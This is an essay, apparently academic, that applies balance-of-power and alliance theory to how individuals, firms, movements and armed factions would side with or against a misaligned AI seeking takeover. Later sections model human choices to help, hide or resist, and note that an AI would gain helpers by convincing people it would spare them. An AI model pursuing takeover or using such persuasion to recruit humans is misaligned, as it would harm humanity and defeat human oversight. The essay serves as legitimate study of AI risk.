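# Applying state alliance theory to individuals and factions facing an AI

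## Balancing, bandwagoning and the level of analysis

Alliance theory, a branch of international relations, tries to explain how states choose sides when one of them grows strong enough to threaten or dominate the rest. The others may combine against that state or join it. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have used this reasoning to ask whether people, companies and armed groups would unite against an AI system that was gaining control over human affairs, or join it.

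Each conquest makes an aggressor's next one harder if the remaining states unite against it, and easier if they join it. In the first case, a distant great power can stay out of most quarrels. During the Cold War, American governments mostly believed that states would join the aggressor. They justified the long war in Vietnam by the fear that allies would defect if the United States withdrew, as the political scientist Stephen Walt recounts in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987).

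### Four responses to a stronger state

A state balances when it opposes the stronger or more threatening party, either by building up its own strength or by allying with others. It bandwagons when it joins that party, for safety or for gain. A state that hides stays out of the contest and tries to escape notice. A buck-passing state wants the strong state stopped but leaves others to oppose it.

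European states responded to Nazi Germany by balancing, bandwagoning, hiding and buck-passing. Britain balanced after March 1939, when it armed in earnest and promised to defend Poland. Italy bandwagoned in June 1940 by declaring war on France when Germany had nearly beaten it. Many small countries hid, each hoping, as Winston Churchill put it, that the crocodile would eat it last. The Soviet Union signed a pact with Germany in August 1939 and left the fighting to Britain and France, which looks like buck-passing. But Randall Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, considered whether the pact was bandwagoning instead, and concluded that the two are almost impossible to tell apart when a state's aim is to turn an attack elsewhere.

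### Power, threat or profit

Kenneth Waltz gave the debate its modern form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He starts from anarchy, which in this field means that no authority above the actors can protect them or enforce their agreements. A state in anarchy has to secure its own survival before it can safely pursue anything else. Power is a means to survival, and a state that joins the strongest coalition to share its power exposes itself to the partner most able to harm it. Waltz therefore argues that secondary states that are free to choose "flock to the weaker side", where they are safer and their partners value them more. On this view, the strongest state provokes opposition simply by being the strongest, whatever its leaders intend.

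Walt kept the prediction of balancing and changed its target. In an article of 1985, and then in the 1987 book, he argued that states balance against the most threatening state, which need not be the most powerful one. He built threat out of four components:

- Aggregate power is the sum of a state's resources, such as its population, industry and armed forces.
- Geographic proximity counts because a nearby state can usually do more harm than a distant one.
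- Offensive capability is the part of a state's strength that it can use to attack others.
- Perceived intentions are what other governments believe about how aggressive the state is.

The world wars show why Walt thought power alone explained too little. Britain, France and Russia held 27.9 per cent of the world's industrial production when they fought Germany and Austria-Hungary, which held 19.2 per cent, according to figures in Walt's *Testing Theories of Alliance Formation* (1988). After Russia left the war and the United States entered it, the Allied share reached 51.7 per cent. In the Second World War, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union outspent Germany on defence by roughly 4.5 to 1. States that balanced against power alone would have had no reason to join the stronger side. On Walt's account, states joined it because Germany's conduct made it more dangerous than its resources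 alone did. The early Cold War fits the same pattern. In 1950 the United States produced about 40 per cent of gross world product and the Soviet Union 13.5 per cent, yet Western Europe allied with the United States.

Walt allowed for exceptions. He expected weak states, and states that cannot find a credible ally, to be only "somewhat" more likely to bandwagon than strong and well-connected ones.

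Schweller first objects to Walt's definition of bandwagoning. Waltz had used the term to mean joining the stronger coalition, but Walt redefined it as aligning with the source of danger. Under that definition, a state that nobody threatens cannot bandwagon, and Walt looked for evidence only among states that faced a serious external threat. Schweller thought this left out the most common motive, gain. Italy wanted territory in 1940 far more than it wanted protection from Germany. Stalin was eager to fight Japan in 1945 because the war was nearly won and the spoils were close. In 1805 Bavaria supported Napoleon with 20,000 troops in return for his pledge to enlarge the power of its ruling house. Schweller compared such states to delegates at a party convention who move to the likely nominee in the hope of later favours. Waltz had also used party nominations as a comparison, but to show how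 states differ. Some states also join a side because they believe it represents the future, as many poorer countries did with communism.

To predict which states will do this, Schweller compared how much a state would sacrifice to gain things it does not have (*x*) with how much it would sacrifice to defend what it has (*y*). The difference *x − y* measures its interest in changing the existing order. A state with a strongly negative result is satisfied, and it balances or passes the buck. A state with a positive result is "revisionist". If its aims are limited, it follows a larger aggressor and shares the gains. If its aims are unlimited, it becomes the aggressor that others follow. Schweller put states that would sacrifice little for either purpose near the middle. They tend to appease, to drift towards the apparent winner or to keep their distance. The subtraction loses information, since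 a state that would sacrifice a great deal for both purposes gets the same score as a state that would sacrifice nothing for either.

Walt and Schweller disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they studied different groups of states. Walt surveyed threatened states, mainly in the Middle East and Southwest Asia, and found that most of them balanced. Schweller drew examples from five centuries of mostly European diplomacy to show that states with something to gain often join the stronger side. Neither set of cases establishes how often states in general balance.

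### How often states balance

Waltz held that the tendency towards balance was universal. In *The Balance of Power in World History*, Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007) tested this claim with eight case studies from outside modern Europe, including the Assyrian empire of 900–600 BCE, the rise of Rome, ancient China, and East Asia between 1300 and 1900. The editors chose these cases because scholars had built the theory on modern European history, which could not show whether it held elsewhere. The outcome was repeatedly hegemony, the dominance of one state over the others. Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) also presented the project in an article, *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*.

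States may have balanced against an aggressor and still lost, so Kaufman and colleagues looked at behaviour as well as results. They set out several reasons why balancing might come too late or be too weak. Every state benefits when others stop the aggressor, even if it contributes nothing, so each is tempted to wait for the rest. Governments are often unsure which neighbour is the real danger. The aggressor can also offer individual members of a coalition a reward for leaving it.

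European history supports the theory better, within limits. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, examined five centuries of coalitions and found that European states frequently combined against a state that threatened to dominate the continent, but much less often against the leading sea power. When power in the global maritime system was more concentrated, fewer and smaller coalitions opposed the leader, and more and larger alliances formed on its side. Levy and Thompson attribute the difference to sea powers caring more about access to markets than about taking land from other great powers. That explanation fits Walt's theory better than Waltz's.

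Scholars can reach conflicting counts even for a single well-documented decade. Schweller lists France in the 1930s among the states that gave way to Hitler, while Walt stresses how vigorously the democracies responded after March 1939. *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a post on the blog Duck of Minerva, summarises a review essay on four books about the subject. The essay concludes that the stronger versions of the theory cannot survive the evidence, and that a weak version survives only by separating the pressures Waltz described from the outcomes he predicted. Schweller (1997), in *New Realist Research on Alliances*, had already suggested a more useful question: since history shows that states both balance and bandwagon, under what conditions do they do one or the other?

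The most recent case is still unresolved. In January, Walt (2026) wrote in *The Balance-of-Power Theory Strikes Again* that nobody should be surprised at how the world was reacting to Donald Trump's threats. What American allies were doing at the time was mostly described as hedging, a milder term than balancing. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Will U.S. Allies Succeed in Hedging Against the United States?* describes allies trying to reduce their dependence on Washington and finding this easier to announce than to carry out. Their hedging may turn into balancing, but it is some way short of an alliance against the United States.

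### Levels and units

The debate so far has moved between two kinds of claim. Some claims are about the whole system of states, such as the claim that a balance tends to form when one state grows too strong. Others are about a particular state, such as the claim that France will ally against Germany. The two kinds differ in their level of analysis, which is the scale at which an explanation works, such as the whole system, the state or the individual. In *The Level-of-Analysis Problem in International Relations*, Singer (1961) criticized scholars for moving between levels as the needs of the moment required, which he called "vertical drift".

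Singer compared two levels of analysis, the international system and the state. A scholar who studies the system can see the whole pattern of conflict and alliance, but has to treat states as nearly identical, like billiard balls that differ only in position and speed. A scholar who studies states can ask how a government arrived at its goals and who influenced it, but gets a more fragmented picture and is tempted to exaggerate the differences between countries. Singer thought both levels were legitimate, but he objected to switching between them in the middle of a study and to adding up findings from both as if they were the same kind of thing.

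Singer illustrated the difficulty with two propositions. The first, at the level of the system, is that conflict between the two most powerful states tends to divide the whole system into two camps. The second, at the level of the state, is that a powerful state in conflict with an equal tends to press its weaker neighbours to join it. Both may be true of the same events, but a researcher would test the first by looking at the overall pattern of alliances and the second by looking at how particular governments behaved. Singer argued that researchers must translate one finding to the other's level before combining the two.

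Waltz's theory needs this translation. He said it explains the results of what states do, and that those results may not appear in any state's motives or policies. Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, noted a tension between that aim and the way later scholars applied his ideas in their own research. Fiammenghi (2011), in *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics*, gives a simple case. State B is growing stronger. State A builds up enough strength to match it, while C, D and E do nothing. A balance has formed, as the theory predicts for the system, although three of the four states facing B did not balance. Anyone who used the theory to forecast that C would balance would have been wrong.

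The unit of analysis, meaning the actor whose choice a theory explains, is easy to confuse with Singer's level of analysis. Yurdusev (2007), in *"Level of Analysis" and "Unit of Analysis"*, describes the unit as a matter of what to study and the level as a matter of how to study it. When we explain Italy's entry into the war in 1940, for example, the unit is Italy at every level. A system-level explanation would point to Germany's victories, which had overturned the distribution of power in Europe. A state-level explanation would point to a regime that wanted to dominate the Mediterranean, and an individual-level explanation to Mussolini's belief that the strong deserve to rule. The unit would change if we asked instead about the choice of an Italian general or a shipbuilder in Genoa.

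Suppose that France balanced against Germany before 1914, first by allying with Russia and later by drawing close to Britain. We still couldn't infer how a particular official in the French foreign ministry acted. He may have argued against the Russian alliance and lost, drafted the treaty because it was his job, or sold a copy of it to the German embassy. France balanced in each of these cases. The official could also resign, emigrate or take a bribe. France had none of these options and had to remain Germany's neighbor.

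In October 1946 the Iranian government moved against the Tudeh, a Soviet-backed party, although the United States had not firmly promised to help. Walt treats Iran's policy as balancing against the Soviet Union. By the Shah's account, however, the prime minister, Ahmad Qavam, feared the Soviet reaction, and the Shah had to order him to act. If that account is right, a prediction that Iran would balance was correct, but the same prediction about Qavam would have been wrong until the Shah overruled him.

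Whether an alignment counts as balancing or bandwagoning can depend on the unit of analysis. Steven David, one of the critics Schweller discusses, argued that leaders of fragile governments sometimes align with a hostile foreign power to protect themselves from more dangerous enemies, often at home. Such an alignment is bandwagoning if the unit is the state, but balancing if the unit is the leader, because he has found help against whoever is most likely to overthrow him.

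### From states to people facing an AI

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. AI takeover means that one or more AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. Misalignment does not have to lead to takeover, since a misaligned AI may lack the means or a reason to take control. Alliance theory becomes relevant when an AI is strong enough to look like a rising power but weak enough that human choices can still affect the result.

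Several kinds of actor besides states would face those choices. A person decides for themselves, often with a family to consider. A firm has owners, managers and employees, and its competitors may gain from whatever it refuses to do. A movement is many people pursuing a common cause, usually with no one who can command them all. An armed faction has its own fighters and leaders but is not a recognised state.

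Of these, the armed faction is the most like the actors for which scholars built the theory, and students of civil war already use it to explain how factions ally. Kaufman and colleagues had to decide whether to include such groups in their study of states. They give the example of Hezbollah, which could be seen as an independent actor, as part of the Lebanese state or as an instrument of Syria or Iran. Their rule of thumb was to include any actor that behaved autonomously in dealings between states, especially if it controlled military force. Some factions meet that test, but a software company or a single engineer ordinarily does not. This is a reason to apply the theory to them cautiously, though it does not prove that the theory fails.

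The rising power also changes, from a state with a territory and a government to one or more AI systems. Britain, France and Russia combined against Germany, but this does not by itself show that banks, protest movements, militias or engineers would combine against a misaligned AI. That claim involves different actors and a different opponent, so it needs its own evidence. The question is which of these actors we should still expect to balance, and under what conditions.

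## When the theory itself expects balancing

Waltz set only two conditions for balance-of-power politics: the order must be anarchic, and its units must wish to survive. Neither requires territory, armies or governments, so both could in principle hold for people, firms and movements.

The wish to survive is the easier condition to meet. Waltz assumed that states seek at least to survive and at most to dominate all the others. His theory can hold even if some states choose to merge with a neighbour and disappear, and it fails only if all states stop caring about survival.

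Anarchy is a harder condition to meet. Waltz contrasted it with life inside a country, where public agencies defend citizens so that they need not prepare to defend themselves. He also described states as sovereign, meaning that each decides for itself how to handle its problems, including whether to seek help and what to promise in return. A state under great pressure can still be sovereign, but a bank clerk is not, because courts and tax offices can make binding decisions without the clerk's consent.

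Waltz thought the tendency towards balance was universal in anarchic systems, but not among political actors in general. His counter-example was the contest for an American party's presidential nomination. While the party has no clear favourite, several candidates compete, and some form coalitions to hold others back, much as states do. Once someone looks like the winner, nearly all the others join that person. Party members want a leader even while they disagree about who it should be, whereas no great power wants another to lead.

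Waltz concluded that joining the winner of a leadership contest is sensible when even the losers can gain and losing does not put their security at risk. For example, Hillary Clinton lost the 2008 Democratic nomination to Barack Obama, endorsed him within days and became his Secretary of State. Balancing is sensible when one coalition's victory would leave its weaker members at the mercy of its stronger ones. Germany and the Soviet Union divided Poland between them, and less than two years later Germany invaded the Soviet Union, which had no court to appeal to.

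The rule for balancing concerns partners in a victory, so it applies even to an actor that is sure to be on the winning side. It doesn't account for the chance of success. Waltz did, by adding that the weaker coalition is safer only if it can gather enough strength to deter an attack. He cited Thucydides, who recorded that in the Peloponnesian War the lesser Greek cities saw powerful Athens as the tyrant and weaker Sparta as their liberator. Sparta had the most feared army in Greece, so joining it had a real chance of success.

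### An employee, a firm and a movement

Suppose a misaligned AI is gaining influence in a country where the courts and the police still work. An accountant's employer is handing it more and more decisions, and she has argued against this and lost. She keeps her savings, her legal rights and probably her job. If she helps the AI, she may be promoted, and if the company breaks its contract with her, she can sue. Her position is close to that of a defeated candidate, so by Waltz's own reasoning we should expect her to join the AI's side.

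Her employer's competitors can also gain by using the AI. Losing is more dangerous for them because a firm can go bankrupt, but where the law works, bankruptcy is orderly and leaves the owners and staff free to start again. A firm can also ask a competition authority to restrain a dominant rival, while no state can count on such help in anarchy. Waltz's theory therefore gives firms only a weak reason to combine against the AI.

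What a movement can gain from a powerful AI depends on its purpose. A patients' movement that wants new medicines may benefit. A movement that exists to stop the AI has nothing to gain by joining it, although individual members can always leave and look after their own careers. Defeat does not threaten such a movement's security, because it can lose a vote this year and campaign again next year. Waltz's case for bandwagoning therefore only half applies, because it depends on both security in defeat and something to gain by joining.

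Now suppose the AI has disabled the law. Judges may still sit, but no official will enforce a judgment against the AI. The AI can honour or ignore the accountant's contract as it chooses, and her past help gives her no leverage over the AI. The firm's shares, patents and contracts exist only because courts recognise them, so it is unclear what would be left of the firm besides people, buildings and machines. The movement can no longer count on campaigning again next year. If any of the three joined the AI, it would be the weak partner of a much stronger winner, and Waltz calls balancing sensible in that situation. They would differ in how much they could lose and in whether they could hold the AI to a promise.

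While the law works, the accountant can oppose the AI fairly safely and might succeed, but she has little reason to. Once the law no longer works, she has a strong reason but much less chance of success. She can avoid this problem only by looking ahead. Waltz's rules concern how the actors will stand after someone has won, so if she expects the contest to end as a conquest that puts the AI beyond the law, rather than as a nomination, she ought to oppose it while her contract still holds.

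People have mistaken one for the other. In January 1933 the conservative politician Franz von Papen helped make Hitler chancellor and became vice-chancellor himself, confident that he and his allies could control the new government. In the summer of 1934 Hitler's men murdered two of Papen's closest associates and put Papen under house arrest.

Disabling the law would create only temporary anarchy. An AI that won lasting control would be an authority above everyone, able to protect people and enforce their agreements if it chose to. Balance-of-power politics would apply only while the law could not restrain the AI and the AI did not yet control everyone else.

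The law would not have to fail for every purpose during that interval either. Waltz recognised only anarchy and hierarchy as kinds of order, but he conceded that real societies mix the two. Police might still arrest burglars when no court could enforce the law against the AI. People would then face the AI in anarchy while still living under law with one another, and this would help them to balance. Their government could tax them to pay for resistance and punish those who broke their agreements with each other, whereas allied states have no government above them to do this.

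### Imitation and selection

Waltz did not assume that states are rational, but he expected competition to push them to act sensibly. If some states do relatively well, the others will imitate them or fail, much as firms that misjudge their customers lose money until they change or close. After many contests, most of the remaining states are those that looked after themselves or copied states that did. Their conduct tends to produce balances of power whether or not anyone intends one.

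Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870, and the major continental powers soon copied its military staff system. Britain and the United States did not, which Waltz took as a sign that they stood outside the immediate competition. He thought competition also pushed the Bolsheviks to act like other states. Trotsky expected to issue some revolutionary proclamations as foreign minister and then close the ministry. But in 1922 Lenin sent a conventional diplomat, Georgy Chicherin, to a conference in Genoa and advised him to avoid big words. Chicherin secured an agreement with Germany.

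France could copy the Prussian general staff because it had survived its defeat, losing Alsace and part of Lorraine but remaining a great power. Selection of this kind works only if some actors fail, others see why, and the contest stays open long enough for them to use the lesson. An irreversible AI takeover would end the contest. Those who had wrongly joined the AI could not change their policy, and nobody else would be free to learn from their mistake.

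Waltz could answer that actors learn without dying. He noted that few states die, while many firms do, and he thought states also act out of fear of what happens to those that fail. People can fear an AI takeover that has never happened and draw lessons from past conquests and coups. But this requires foresight, which Waltz's mechanism was supposed to make less necessary.

Smaller contests would also come before any takeover, and participants may learn the opposite lesson from them. A firm that refuses a profitable AI system loses customers to one that adopts it, and this competition recurs every year. Selection then works much as Waltz described, but it leaves a market full of firms that depend on the AI.

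John Mearsheimer, another theorist of great-power politics, objects to Waltz's treatment of rationality even for states. In *Reckless States and Realism*, he argues that if states often behave recklessly, as Waltz allowed, the world should be more competitive than Waltz's theory describes. He suggests that the theory's greatest virtue is explaining how the world should work. Mearsheimer's own theory assumes that states are rational, which removes the need for repeated rounds. But a forecast about an AI takeover would then depend on people and firms correctly judging a danger none of them had met before.

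### The domestic analogy

Applying a theory of states to individuals reverses the older "domestic analogy", an argument from individuals to states. Hedley Bull, who brought the term into general use, defined it as the argument that states, like individuals, can live in order only if they stand in awe of a common power. *Reflections on the Domestic Analogy* quotes a fuller version, in which order among states requires people to reproduce domestic institutions on a universal scale. The analogy thus includes two claims, that anarchy makes everyone insecure and that the remedy is a common ruler, but only the first matters for balancing.

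Thomas Hobbes gave the diagnosis its best-known form in *Leviathan* (1651), where he imagined people living without any government. He thought them roughly equal, because even the weakest can kill the strongest, either by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. He thought them even more equal in mind, because prudence is only experience, and equal time gives people equal experience of whatever they attend to equally. Equal ability gives them equal hope of getting what they want, so two people who want the same thing become enemies. Anyone who plants and builds can expect others to come "with forces united" to take the harvest and perhaps the builder's life. Since nobody can trust anybody, the most reasonable protection is to strike first and keep mastering others until no one left is strong enough to be a danger.

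Hobbes doubted that a war of every man against every man had ever existed worldwide. He was surer about kings, who he said in every age stand like gladiators with their weapons pointed at one another. In *The Domestic Analogy Revisited* (2016), Grewal reports the historian Richard Tuck's suggestion that early modern philosophers looked first at the anarchy among princes and then imagined individuals in the same condition. If Tuck is right, arguing from states to individuals is at least as old as the reverse.

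Hobbes also saw a difference between states and individuals. Kings who stay armed against each other protect the industry of their subjects, so anarchy among states does not bring the misery that it brings to individuals. Bull took this further in *The Anarchical Society* (1977). Following Spinoza, he observed that a person has to sleep, falls ill and grows old, whereas a state can keep guard without depending on the health of any one member. A single act can kill a person, but war has only occasionally wiped out a defeated people, and defeated states often recover. States are also less equal than people, since great powers can threaten small ones far more than the reverse. Bull thought that nuclear weapons might change this by making war a single final blow and giving the weakest state the means to destroy the strongest.

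Scholars disagree about what Hobbes concluded about relations between states. Many international relations theorists treat him as a founder of realism, the school to which Waltz belongs, and read him as saying that states live in permanent war. Others extend his argument and call for a world government. Grewal points out that Hobbes never proposed one, although he knew that Roman emperors and medieval popes had claimed to rule the world. Bull's explanation was that states face less danger than individuals would without a government. Grewal accepts this and adds that Hobbes expected a well-ordered state to change its citizens' passions, so that a world of such states would be peaceful without a common ruler.

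Some of the evidence for the realist reading of Hobbes is weak. Its supporters often cite a passage that denies any hope of lasting peace between nations. But the passage comes from a late dialogue, and Grewal notes that Hobbes gave the words to a lawyer whose opinions the dialogue seems designed to undermine.

On either Bull's or Grewal's account, persons and states behave differently in anarchy, so a theory of one may not apply to the other. A state that balances and loses a battle can usually fight on, but a person who resists alone may be dead the same day. States can also spy on one another, and Grewal notes that Hobbes put intelligence first among the needs of a state's defence. A lone person has little means of finding out who is dangerous. Persons therefore have more reason than states to hide or submit. But their rough equality favours balancing, because it makes combining more effective.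 Ten farmers can overpower almost any man, while ten small states may be no match for a great power.

Grewal's reading also raises the possibility that people might keep cooperating for a while after an AI had disabled the law, if living under good government had changed their passions. Hobbes gives little support for this, because his example of life without a common power was people who had lived under a peaceful government and then fell into civil war.

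### Equality and a more capable AI

The equality Hobbes described rests on facts about human bodies and lives, few of which hold for an AI. An AI does not sleep or grow old. If it runs as many copies on many computers, destroying one copy is not like killing a person. In these respects an AI is more like one of Bull's states than like an individual. Equality of mind doesn't hold either, because a thousand copies of an AI can gather a thousand days of experience in one day, and if they can pool it, each copy can use all of it.

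The stronger side could also combine. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) compares AI to the giant on the frontispiece of Hobbes's *Leviathan*, whose body is made up of several hundred small figures. The essay connects this image with "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", a phrase that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, used for millions of AI instances working together. In Hobbes's example, the strongest man is alone and the others unite against him, but an AI of the kind Amodei described would have its own copies as allies. They might agree more easily than people do, though copies with different tasks or instructions might not.

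Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, call it an open question whether artificial persons would be roughly our equals in the philosopher John Rawls's sense. Rawls thought that questions of justice arise among people similar enough in their powers that no one can dominate the rest and the others can unite to block anyone's plans. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar are mainly concerned with whether an AI could count as a person, which they think requires only abilities broadly comparable to an ordinary human's. An AI could meet that standard and still be far stronger than any human, and having equal moral standing would not give people any power to stop it.

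Waltz's theory requires much less equality than Hobbes's. Germany was far stronger than Belgium in 1914, but Waltz's theory still predicts that a state in Belgium's position will seek safety with Germany's opponents if together they can be strong enough. An AI more capable than any one person or state would therefore leave room for balancing if the opponents who could realistically combine against it were strong enough together. An AI's dependence on people could keep it weaker than such a coalition for some time. While people still supply its electricity, replace its chips and guard its buildings, an ordinary engineer could do it serious damage. That dependence would shrink if robots took over the work or if the AI found enough people willing to protect it.

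In chapter 31 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes argues that people set up sovereigns by agreement only because none of them could master the rest by force. A man of "power irresistible" would have needed no agreement, because his power alone would have given him dominion over everyone. Hobbes was explaining God's right to rule, but the case also shows a limit of Waltz's theory. If no possible coalition can deter or defeat the AI, Waltz's proviso fails, and joining the weaker side no longer makes anyone safer.

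People may also submit to a power that they could still resist. Grewal contrasts a commonwealth that equals create by consent with what Hobbes called a commonwealth "by acquisition", in which people accept a ruler because they fear him. Hobbes held that even these subjects owe obedience only as long as the ruler can protect them, and that no one can give up the right to resist an attempt on their life. They submit in exchange for protection, so submitting to an AI on these terms makes sense only if it would still have a reason to protect people after it stopped needing them.

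Nobody is likely to know exactly when an AI has become too strong for any coalition to stop. A visible difference in strength could discourage resistance before that point. Glen Newey, one of the scholars Grewal discusses, suggests that obvious inequality keeps states from striking first out of fear. If enough people wrongly conclude that an AI is already unstoppable, they will submit or hide, and the coalition that could have stopped it will not form.

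## What states, firms, movements and persons stand to lose

Nearly every person and organisation meets Waltz's condition that actors wish to survive, but surviving means something different for each. When Germany annexed Austria in March 1938, the Austrian state ceased to exist, while most Austrians went on living much as before. An Austrian postman who cared only about staying alive was safer cheering the German troops than shooting at them, though cheering would not have protected him if he was Jewish.

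### How states die

Tanisha Fazal's *The Return of Conquest?* (2022) defines state death as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. From 1816 to 1945, a state disappeared every three years on average, although the world had only about a third as many states as it has now. About a quarter of all states in that period died violently at some point. Kinstler's Hebrew essay *How States Die* (2026) reports that an earlier book by Fazal counted 66 deaths among 207 states by 2000, most of them violent.

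Violent state deaths almost stopped after 1945. In *Membership Has Its Privileges*, Fazal and Griffiths (2014) count two, South Vietnam and Kuwait, against 140 births of new states. Fazal later wrote that the occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq after the American invasions also qualify as state deaths, though the United States did not change either country's borders.

Fazal gives a norm against conquest much of the credit for the decline in state deaths after 1945. Governments wrote the norm into the United Nations Charter, and the United States had its own reasons to enforce it. *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025) casts doubt on this explanation. In the developing world alone, sovereign states did not become less likely to die after 1945. "Territorial contenders", groups that hold territory without recognition as states, did become less likely to die, although a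 norm between sovereign states should not protect them.

Strength protects a state less well than balance-of-power theory suggests. *State Death in the International System* (Fazal 2004) used event history analysis, which estimates how the risk of an event varies with time and circumstances. It found that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die than other states, and that the link between a state's power and its survival was tenuous. Each rival fears that the other will seize the buffer first, and neither can credibly promise to leave it alone. Austria, Prussia and Russia divided Poland in this way between 1772 and 1795.

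States that die can return, as Poland did in 1918 and Kuwait did after seven months. About half of the states that have died violently since 1816 later returned, and Fazal found that nationalist resistance was an important predictor of which ones did. A state can therefore benefit later from resistance that fails at the time, though the Poles who died in the 1863 uprising did not themselves benefit in this way.

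A state can also survive the mass death of its people. Cambodia remained a state under the Khmer Rouge, who killed or starved about a fifth of its population between 1975 and 1979. Fazal and Griffiths argue that the norm against conquest has made the world safer for states, though not necessarily for their citizens. An AI could likewise leave every border and government in place, so long as the ministers obeyed it. No state would have died by Fazal's definition, because none would have formally handed its foreign policy to another state.

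### Firms, movements and persons

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 for $54.20 a share. Within days he dismissed about half the staff, and the next year he merged the company into another of his, so Twitter, Inc. no longer exists. The shareholders did well from the takeover, even though it went badly for many employees. An AI that wanted a firm's data centres could offer to buy them. As long as money still bought things, the owners could accept without risking their lives or even their savings.

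Movements can outlive their members. Susan B. Anthony campaigned for half a century for American women's right to vote and died in 1906, fourteen years before the Nineteenth Amendment guaranteed it. A movement can also end without anyone being hurt, because it has won or its members have lost interest. A movement against an AI stands to lose its cause, because a lasting takeover would leave the next generation no chance of winning. Armed factions fall in between. Their fighters can die for the cause, or the faction can dissolve by agreement, as Colombia's FARC guerrillas did in 2017, when they handed over their weapons and most of them returned to civilian life.

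Poland became a state again after 123 years, but a person's death is permanent, which is one reason for people to flee, hide or submit. Submitting is often the safest way for a person to stay alive, whereas a state that submits completely to a foreign power has died by Fazal's definition.

### Helping or resisting

Suppose the accountant whose employer relied more and more on the AI must now help or resist it, before the outcome is known. Let *p* be the probability that the AI wins. If it wins, a helper will be better off than a resister by *G*, which might consist of safety, income or being left in peace. If it loses, a resister will be better off than a helper by *L*, since people tend to honour those who resisted and punish those who helped the enemy. Around the liberation of France, for example, resistance fighters and crowds killed roughly 9,000 suspected collaborators without a regular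 trial.

By helping instead of resisting, the accountant gains *G* with probability *p* and loses *L* with probability 1 − *p*. Helping is the better choice for her when

*pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*.

This takes for granted that her own choice does not change *p*, and that the AI would in fact treat its helpers better.

Let *p* = 0.9, *G* = 0.4 and *L* = 1. The left side is 0.36 and the right side is 0.10, so she helps the AI, even though backing the losing side would hurt her two and a half times as much if humans won as if the AI won. She would resist only if *p* fell below *L*/(*G* + *L*), which is about 0.71.

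Her opinion of the AI doesn't affect this calculation. She may think that its victory would be a disaster, but she would suffer most of that disaster whichever side she had taken, so only the difference between how it would treat helpers and resisters matters. This contradicts Walt's prediction that greater threats meet more opposition. An AI with a reputation for hunting down its enemies is more threatening, but the reputation also makes *G* larger, which gives each person individually a better reason to help.

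Now suppose that the AI's victory would kill everyone, including its helpers, so *G* is zero. With the other numbers unchanged, resisting is better, by 0.10 to 0, and it is still better at *p* = 0.99, by 0.01 to 0. However likely the AI is to win, the wish to survive gives her no reason to help it.

She may also help the AI because it pays her at once. She keeps the benefit for a while whichever side wins, so the payment raises *G* and lowers *L* by the same amount. A payment worth 0.15 would make *G* 0.15 and *L* 0.85. At *p* = 0.9, *pG* is then 0.135 and (1 − *p*)*L* is 0.085, so she helps an AI that will kill her. A threat to harm her now would work in the same way. She might also help because she does not believe that extinction is coming.

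### Hiding

Many people would want to hide instead. Savic and Shirkey (2017), in *Uncertainty, Threat, and International Security*, count inaction as hiding only if a state has recognised the threat, so by their standard someone who has not noticed the AI's growing influence is not hiding. States hide because they hope the danger will pass, because they think provoking the stronger side is the surest way to be attacked, or because they expect to lose too much by either balancing or bandwagoning. In the 1930s, the smaller states of East Central Europe mixed hiding with bandwagoning, which Savic and Shirkey call disastrous.

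For persons, hiding can work much better. At least 25,000 Jews went into hiding in the Netherlands during the German occupation, and roughly two-thirds of them survived. The Germans deported 107,000 Jews from the country, of whom about 5,000 survived. Those in hiding depended on other people to shelter them, feed them and forge their ration cards. Their hosts were resisting the occupation at the risk of their own lives, so hiding can require someone else to resist.

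The option to hide changes the accountant's choice a good deal. Suppose *G* is still 0.4 and *L* is still 1, and that a hider ends up 0.2 better off than a resister if the AI wins and 0.2 worse off if it loses. Hiding then beats resisting once *p* is above 0.5. Compared with a hider, a helper ends up 0.2 better off if the AI wins and 0.8 worse off if it loses, so helping beats hiding only once *p* is above 0.8. The accountant therefore resists below 0.5, hides between 0.5 and 0.8, and helps above 0.8. When she could not hide, she resisted up to 0.71. In this example, the AI loses some helpers when people can hide, but the resistance loses more supporters. Other numbers would move these boundaries, and if hiding were bad enough for her, it would never be the best choice.

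### Three ways for an AI to win

An AI that wins could kill everyone, leave people alive but disempowered (without any real say over their future), or treat its helpers well and its opponents badly. The table below compares these outcomes at *p* = 0.9, with resisting counted as zero. It assumes throughout that if the AI loses, a helper does worse than a resister by 1 and a hider does worse by 0.2.

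| If the AI wins | Helper's advantage over a resister | Hider's advantage over a resister | Expected value of helping | Expected value of hiding | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.02 | Resist |
| Disempowerment, with everyone treated alike | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.01 | 0.07 | Hide |
| Selective treatment | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.16 | Help |

The 0.1 for disempowerment comes from the danger of the struggle, since an AI that treated everyone alike would not reward its helpers. If resisting carries a one-in-five risk of death, and life under the AI would be worth 0.5, then helpers and hiders can each expect to be 0.1 better off than resisters. Under extinction the same risk matters much less, because those who stay out of the fight will soon die too.

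Extinction is the worst of the three outcomes for people in general, and it gives them the least reason to help. An AI looking for helpers would therefore benefit from convincing people that it would be selective about whom it harms. Governments would want people to believe the opposite, but their warnings could easily backfire. Warning that the AI will take revenge on its opponents gives each listener a reason to help it, whereas warning that it will kill everyone gives them a reason to resist.

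In practice nobody would know which outcome to expect. Suppose the accountant thinks that an AI victory would bring extinction with probability 0.7 and selective treatment otherwise. *G* shrinks from 0.4 to 0.12, and the comparison between helping and resisting becomes 0.108 against 0.10. The 0.3 chance of selective treatment is enough that she would still rather help than resist, although she thinks an AI victory would probably kill her. Hiding would be better than either, with an expected value of 0.034 against 0.008 for helping.

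### People who put something else first

Franz Jägerstätter, an Austrian farmer, refused to fight for Nazi Germany because he thought doing so would be a grave sin. He had three small daughters, and his bishop reminded him of his duty to his family. The authorities beheaded him in August 1943. His refusal could not have shortened the war, and he did not expect it to save his life.

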